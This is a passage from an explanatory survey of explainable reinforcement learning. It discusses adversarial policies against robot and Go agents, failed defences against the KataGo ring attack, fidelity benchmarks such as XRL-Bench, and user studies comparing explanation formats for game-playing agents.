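The last copy has exactly the original's policy, yet it matches fewer of the original's kicks than the copy that always kicks right, because two separate random draws often differ. Counting matches therefore picks the wrong copy. Playing the copies against the original keeper doesn't identify the right one either, since they all score 0.7. Comparing the action probabilities would be better, and a tree could store these at each leaf. VIPER's sampling wouldn't correct the mistake, because its weight for this state is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.

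The last column shows exploitability, which fidelity does not measure. An agent's exploitability is how much more an opponent gets by playing the best possible reply to that agent than it would get against perfect play. It is 0.1 for the copy that always goes right and 0.2 for the one that always goes left. In a large game nobody can compute the best reply, so researchers freeze the agent and train an opponent against it. The trained opponent's gain is a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might exist.

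Milani and colleagues ran a milder test, in which they played their trees against a range of opponents, including other trees and the original networks, and averaged the results. The success rate of MAVIPER's defenders was 44 percentage points higher than that of IVIPER's. This is good evidence that MAVIPER's defenders cope with varied opponents, but an average over existing opponents can hide a weakness that a new opponent would learn to exploit.

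A tree that will replace the network should have low exploitability, but a tree meant to explain the network should share its weaknesses. A much less exploitable tree is therefore a poor explanation. An analyst can check for shared weaknesses by training one adversary against the network and another against the tree, then testing each adversary against the other policy. If the network's adversary can't beat the tree, the tree probably leaves out the weakness that adversary exploits. If the tree's adversary also beats the network, the tree has helped to find a real weakness in the network.

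### Opponents trained against one victim

A trained adversary can provide evidence about a policy that ordinary games don't, even without a tree. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries to play against simulated robots in competitive games such as sumo. They held the victim's policy fixed, which turned the game into a single-agent problem for the attacker by the same algebra that justifies folding. The attacker could see the victim's actions but not its network, and it trained for less than 3% as many steps as the victim had.

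In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of episodes, while an adversarial one won 86%. The adversarial blocker stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its position in the runner's observation with a fixed, typical starting position. They left both policies unchanged. The table shows how often the blocker won.

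| Blocker | Runner sees it | Runner doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | At most 1% |

The adversary evidently won by influencing what the runner saw. A saliency map might have shown that the runner reacts to the blocker's position, but not whether the reaction helps. Seeing the blocker helps the runner by 31 percentage points against the normal blocker and hurts it by at least 85 against the adversary. The usefulness of an observation in a competitive game can therefore be stated only for a particular opponent.

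Gleave and colleagues also recorded the victims' activations and fitted a statistical model to those recorded against a normal opponent. Under this model, the activations caused by the adversaries were the least likely. Other normal opponents mostly produced activations that looked typical, but in sumo between humanoids they looked as unusual as those caused by a randomly moving opponent.

Unusual activations in the victim's network can't be the whole explanation. The activations caused by the random opponent were only slightly more likely than those caused by the adversary, yet the random opponent won less than 1% of games in sumo and the blocking game. The adversary must have learned to cause particular activations that make the victim fall, and the analysis doesn't identify them.

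The attack worked less well in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the adversary controls fewer of the numbers the victim observes, 15 instead of 24. This is plausible, but four-legged robots may also be harder to topple.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. A new adversary then beat the retrained runner at least as often as the first had beaten the original, this time by lying down and tripping it. The change of tactics suggests that retraining had fixed the first weakness but not others.

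### The same approach in Go

The robots weren't especially skilled, so a stronger agent might not have had such weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human. The paper's adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to beat the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million. Amateurs can beat the adversary, so it doesn't win by playing Go well.

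KataGo's own estimates can't explain these losses. Its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a game, and often fell only one move before it lost the ring. A chart of those estimates would accurately show the network's output but mislead readers about the state of the game. Clips chosen using those estimates might also leave out the moves that lost the game.

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differ by a single stone, which breaks the ring. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few groups of them differed sharply at layer 26. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same groups, which suggests that they are connected with the weakness. One could test this by altering only those activations and checking whether KataGo then judges the ring correctly.

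People could also learn to exploit the weakness by studying the adversary's games. One of the researchers, a Go expert, did this and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. Other people have since used the method against several other Go programs. People can provoke the mistake reliably, which is good evidence that they understand when it happens, but not that they understand what goes wrong in the network.

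### Attempts to remove the weakness

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* First, KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to its training. Second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other. Third, they built a new Go program that used a different kind of network, a vision transformer. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. All the programs in the table searched 65,536 positions per move.

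| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in training | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The defences did work against attacks that the programs had trained on. After nine rounds, for example, the final program usually beat all the earlier adversaries. But slight changes to the ring still defeated it, although human players find the new versions no harder to deal with.

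KataGo's developer had suggested that the program has this weakness because its convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbourhoods, learned a local rule that fails for large groups. A transformer doesn't have this restriction but failed too, which counts against that explanation. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is a likely remaining cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never need to learn to handle rings.

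They also say that the programs fail to represent ring shapes. This claim goes further than the evidence, which comes mostly from games. The layer-26 result suggests that KataGo's network responds to whether the ring is complete, so it may detect the ring and misuse the information. Probes and interventions like those used on the Sokoban agent could help determine whether the network fails to represent the ring or represents it and misuses the information.

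The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo's public training project added a "very strong" large network in April 2026, but apparently no one has published a test of whether the ring attack works on it.

Training an adversary for each new network takes a lot of compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses less compute and searches directly for situations in which a policy plays badly. The analyst still has to check whether an opponent could bring about such a situation in a real game.

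The same kind of test gave a more encouraging result in a card game where players can't see each other's hands. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) studied ByteRL, a champion program that plays without looking ahead. An opponent trained against ByteRL won 90% of games. Rubin built agents that look ahead by sampling the cards an opponent might hold. In direct play they were about even with ByteRL or slightly better, but opponents trained against them won only 62% and 69% of games. Direct play alone would not have shown this difference.

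The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the agents that look ahead knew which cards were in the opponent's deck during these attacks, but not in the direct games. Rubin also trained only one attacker against each agent. The lower figures could mean that looking ahead removes weaknesses, or that it makes them harder for this training method to find.

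## Testing whether an explanation is true and useful

Researchers need one test that compares an explanation with the policy and another that measures whether people do better with it, because an explanation can be true without being useful, or the reverse. A printout of every weight in robot A's network is a true account of how A decides, but nobody could use it. Now suppose A lifts whenever it sees robot B's arm raised, and B nearly always raises its arm on reaching the obstacle. The explanation "A lifts when B arrives" is false about the network, but a user who believes it will predict A correctly almost every time.

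### Does the explanation match the policy?

According to Cheng and colleagues, researchers usually test fidelity by removing the features, time steps or training data identified as critical in an explanation and measuring how far the agent's performance falls. Another test is to remove those identified as unimportant, which should have little effect on performance.

These two versions can give different results. Suppose A has two cameras and lifts if either one shows B, and an explanation attributes the lift to camera 1. Covering camera 1 doesn't change A's action, so the explanation fails the first version. Covering camera 2 doesn't change it either, so the explanation passes the second. A researcher needs both versions to learn that camera 1 is enough for A's decision but isn't necessary.

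Running a surrogate policy or a summary in place of the original tests whether the copy contains enough to earn the reward. The tanks' script passed this test although it ignored what the tanks saw, so a good score doesn't show that the copy acts for the same reasons as the original. An agreement rate means little unless it is compared with the rate for always taking the most common action. In one data set from Flappy Bird, a game about flying through gaps, the agent did nothing about ten times as often as it flapped, so a copy that never flapped would agree with about 91% of its decisions.

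The third test is to use the explanation to predict what the policy will do in states that weren't used to make it. This is the hardest test to pass by accident, but its strength depends on which states the researcher picks. The false explanation of A's lifting fails only in states where B arrives with its arm down. These almost never occur in ordinary play, so more recordings of it wouldn't expose the error. Atrey's team moved the bricks in Breakout to create states that could expose a false explanation in the same way.

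### How a baseline can flatter a method

The Atari tests with black and noisy coverings showed that what replaces a removed feature can determine which method scores best. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared seven feature attribution methods on four games whose states are lists of numbers, and five of those methods on two games with images. It used two kinds of fidelity test. One sets features to zero and counts how many of the agent's decisions stay the same. The other adds a little random noise to the features and measures how much the network's output changes.

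Their own method, TabularSHAP, trains an ensemble of decision trees to imitate the agent's recorded choices, then computes Shapley values for the ensemble's input features. On the four games with numerical states, it had the best result in seven of eight comparisons that set features to zero, but in only one of eight that added noise. The table shows its results for Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, averaged over different numbers of altered features.

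| Test | Altering "important" features | Altering "unimportant" features |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero: decisions that stay the same | 13% | 96% |
| Add noise: change in output | 0.45 | 0.52 |

The first row is close to ideal. The second row is backwards, since the features that TabularSHAP called unimportant had the larger effect. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the noise, arguing that perturbation lacks a solid theoretical basis, but setting a feature to zero is also a perturbation. In Cart Pole, a zero means that the cart is in the centre or the pole is upright, depending on the feature, not that the value is unknown.

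The way Xiong and colleagues ranked features may also have favoured some methods. Many methods give negative scores to features that count against an action, so one can rank features by score or by absolute value. Xiong and colleagues tried both and reported the better result. The two saliency methods, including SARFA, produce only positive scores, so both rankings are the same and these methods could not benefit from the choice.

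In the image version of Pong, the test barely distinguished the methods. After the researchers masked the pixels that each method rated unimportant, the agent chose the same action as before only 15% to 17% of the time, about as often as if it had picked at random from Pong's six actions.

XRL-Bench also measures stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. DeepSHAP, which works backwards through the network, was the most stable overall. Stability is desirable but isn't evidence of truth, because an explanation that never changed would be perfectly stable. If A is at the point where it switches from lifting to fighting the fire, a slight change in the input should change a faithful explanation.

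The benchmark involves no human participants, although Milani and colleagues had argued that benchmarks in this field require them. Xiong and colleagues left out human participants because results depend on the testers' skill and because people may prefer the most persuasive explanations. The benchmark also hasn't settled how to compare methods. A year later, *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) still listed the lack of standardised benchmarks among the field's limitations.

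### Do people do better with it?

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared saliency maps with bar charts that break reward down by type, like those described earlier. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent attacks one of four areas at each of 14 decision points. The 124 participants, who had no training in AI, predicted each attack before seeing what the agent did. With each of the agent's actions, one group also saw saliency maps, a second saw reward bars, a third saw both types of explanation, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, all participants described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

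Descriptions from the group with both explanations were significantly better than those from the group with none (p = 0.005), but neither explanation was enough alone. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who saw reward bars did significantly better than those who didn't (p = 0.012), while the advantage of seeing maps was not significant (p = 0.086). The bars also revealed a fault in the agent. It expected penalties for damaging its allies even when attacking enemies, because it had sometimes attacked allies at random during training. Only eight people noticed this, all of whom had seen the bars.

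No group got better at predicting the agent's moves over the session. At three decision points, the people with both explanations predicted worst and those with neither predicted best. People with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues think they had too much information to process. The extra information helped people describe the agent in general, but it could make a particular move harder to predict.

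Someone had to choose those 14 decision points. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested how much such a choice matters. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents on different rewards and showed 133 people clips of them, either random or chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without saliency maps. Participants picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, and gained or lost points for their picks. They also chose which of two agents they would rather have play for them.

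| Clips | Saliency maps | Score for picking objects | Correct choices between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Better clips significantly improved object scores with or without maps. They also improved the choice between agents, but significantly only without maps. Adding maps did not significantly improve performance on either task. However, the statistical tests of the maps were one-sided and could detect only improvement. With random clips, maps roughly halved the object score, and the reported p-value of 0.965 implies that a test for harm would have given about 0.035.

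Most participants didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers. Huber and colleagues suggest that maps are hard to follow in a video and hard for beginners to interpret. One participant couldn't decide whether an agent that looked around more was better or worse. The maps seemed to help people describe the agents' strategies in writing, but this effect wasn't significant either (p = 0.088). The later study *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* replaced the maps with reward bars because of these results.

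Saliency maps can work well when they show the answer directly. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of an agent that had learned to read its moves from hint pixels. Most students thought it was watching the ball until they saw the saliency maps, after which 68% identified the hint pixels. To predict an action, people must also infer what the agent will do in response to what it sees. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports experiments in which saliency maps helped people predict Ms. Pac-Man's moves no more than plain screenshots did.

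### Ratings and results

Asking people whether they understood an explanation is much easier than testing them. Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers rely too heavily on people's own ratings of explanations, which are opinions and can depend on how a question is worded. They propose measuring what people can do with an explanation, such as predict the agent's next action, identify its goal, or find a change to the state that would make it act differently. They also recommend including a group that gets no explanation.

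Next-action prediction can't be used to test an explanation that mentions the action, and it is of little use for testing explanations of a plan that takes hundreds of steps. Goal identification avoids these problems, but it requires training a separate agent for each possible goal.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran such a test with 100 people. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. Participants saw a game state with an explanation of one agent's decision and had to identify that agent's goal. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

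| Explanation | Correct goals | Rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but their answers with it were little better than guesses. When they were very confident about an answer based on the sentence, they were right only 21% of the time. The reward forecasts got the lowest ratings but the second-best results. Overall, Towers and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and people's ratings of how well they understood an explanation or how easy it made the task. Madumal's causal explanations also improved people's predictions without improving their ratings.

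Much of the success of the reward forecasts came from the agent that tried to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, accuracy averaged about 30%. The test also suits explanations that show the future, whereas SARFA explains a single move. Puri and colleagues had tested SARFA on people solving chess puzzles, which depend on a single move, and found its maps easier to interpret than earlier ones. The two results are compatible because an explanation's usefulness depends on the question it is meant to answer.

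The study also had no comparison with randomly chosen videos, so we can't tell how much the winning method gained from finding a similar situation and how much from simply letting people watch the agent play.

Ratings can't replace a test of what people learned, but they are still worth collecting. People may ignore an explanation they dislike, and confident wrong answers are a sign that an explanation misleads.

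### What a test for several agents has to add

An explanation can get a perfect score on a test designed for one agent and still leave out coordination. For example, XRL-Bench includes an online basketball game whose state is 520 numbers describing six players and the court, but its fidelity tests check only how the trained agent's own output changes. An attribution could pass them all without showing whether two teammates were working together.

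Some questions should therefore be about two agents at once. In the earlier example, separate graphs for two robots suggested that they fought a fire together, though they never did. Asking participants whether both robots would be at the fire exposes this mistake. The user studies of team summaries included some such questions, for example which robots had to cooperate on a task.

The test should also include new teammates or opponents. Suppose participants learn about robot A while its teammate B lifts nine times in ten. The researcher then replaces B with a robot that lifts three times in ten, and asks whether A should keep lifting. It shouldn't, but participants can work this out only if they learned that A's choice depends on B's help. In a competitive game, the researcher can replace the goalkeeper with one who favours the other side.

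Finally, researchers need to score the team as well as each agent. Decision trees that could each replace one network fairly well did much worse when they replaced a whole team. Removing one agent at a time can also mislead when agents can substitute for each other, so researchers have to remove pairs too. Testing every pair adds 10 tests for five agents and 190 for 20, and testing larger groups adds more.

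When people work with the agents, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring the score, the time taken, and how often teammates get in each other's way or attempt the same job. They point out that a team can complete a task without any explanation, so a high score is evidence that explanations helped only if there is a comparison group that didn't receive them. A fall in conflicts would be more specific evidence that an explanation helped with coordination, but conflicts are harder to define and count.

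### Judging a published result

Five questions help in deciding how much weight a result can bear.

- What did the researchers count as one observation? Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned explanations to laboratory sessions but analysed participants as if they had been assigned individually. If people in a session influenced each other, the p-values are too small. In simulations, 100 episodes from one trained network are evidence about that network, and claims about a training method require several training runs.
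- Who took part, and how many? Towers and colleagues present goal identification as a test for debugging, but they recruited through a crowdsourcing site instead of testing developers. Anderson and colleagues deliberately excluded computer scientists, and 97 of their 124 participants had played at least ten hours of strategy games.
- What was the comparison? A user study needs a group with no explanation or a plain one, such as a screenshot. A fidelity test needs random rankings and more than one way of removing a feature.
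- How large was the environment? Lunar Lander has eight numbers in its state and four actions. A method that works there may be too slow or too hard to read in a basketball game with 520 numbers and 52 actions. For a team, the number of agents matters too.
- Did the evaluators have a stake in the outcome? Xiong and colleagues created both XRL-Bench and the method that won most of its masking tests. In the study by Towers and colleagues, the three best-performing methods came from earlier work by Towers, and SARFA, the only outside method, came last. This doesn't make the results wrong, but it makes an independent repetition more valuable.

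The user studies by Anderson, Huber and Towers all used games set up for research, but *XRL-Bench* includes a case from a commercial product, the online fighting game Naraka: Bladepoint. A bot kept repeating a basic attack when an expert would have followed the first one with a special skill. TabularSHAP indicated that the bot didn't use the skill because its input marked the skill as unavailable. Engineers at NetEase, the game's publisher, traced this to a programming error. After an attack, the game failed to register that the bot was still on the ground. Once they fixed this, the bot learned the combination.

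This is a convincing example of an explanation leading engineers to a real fault, and the successful repair supports the diagnosis. But it is a single case, and the company that reported it developed both the method and the game. It also doesn't show how long the engineers would have needed without the explanation. To measure that, a company could provide explanations for a randomly chosen half of its bug reports and compare the repair times.
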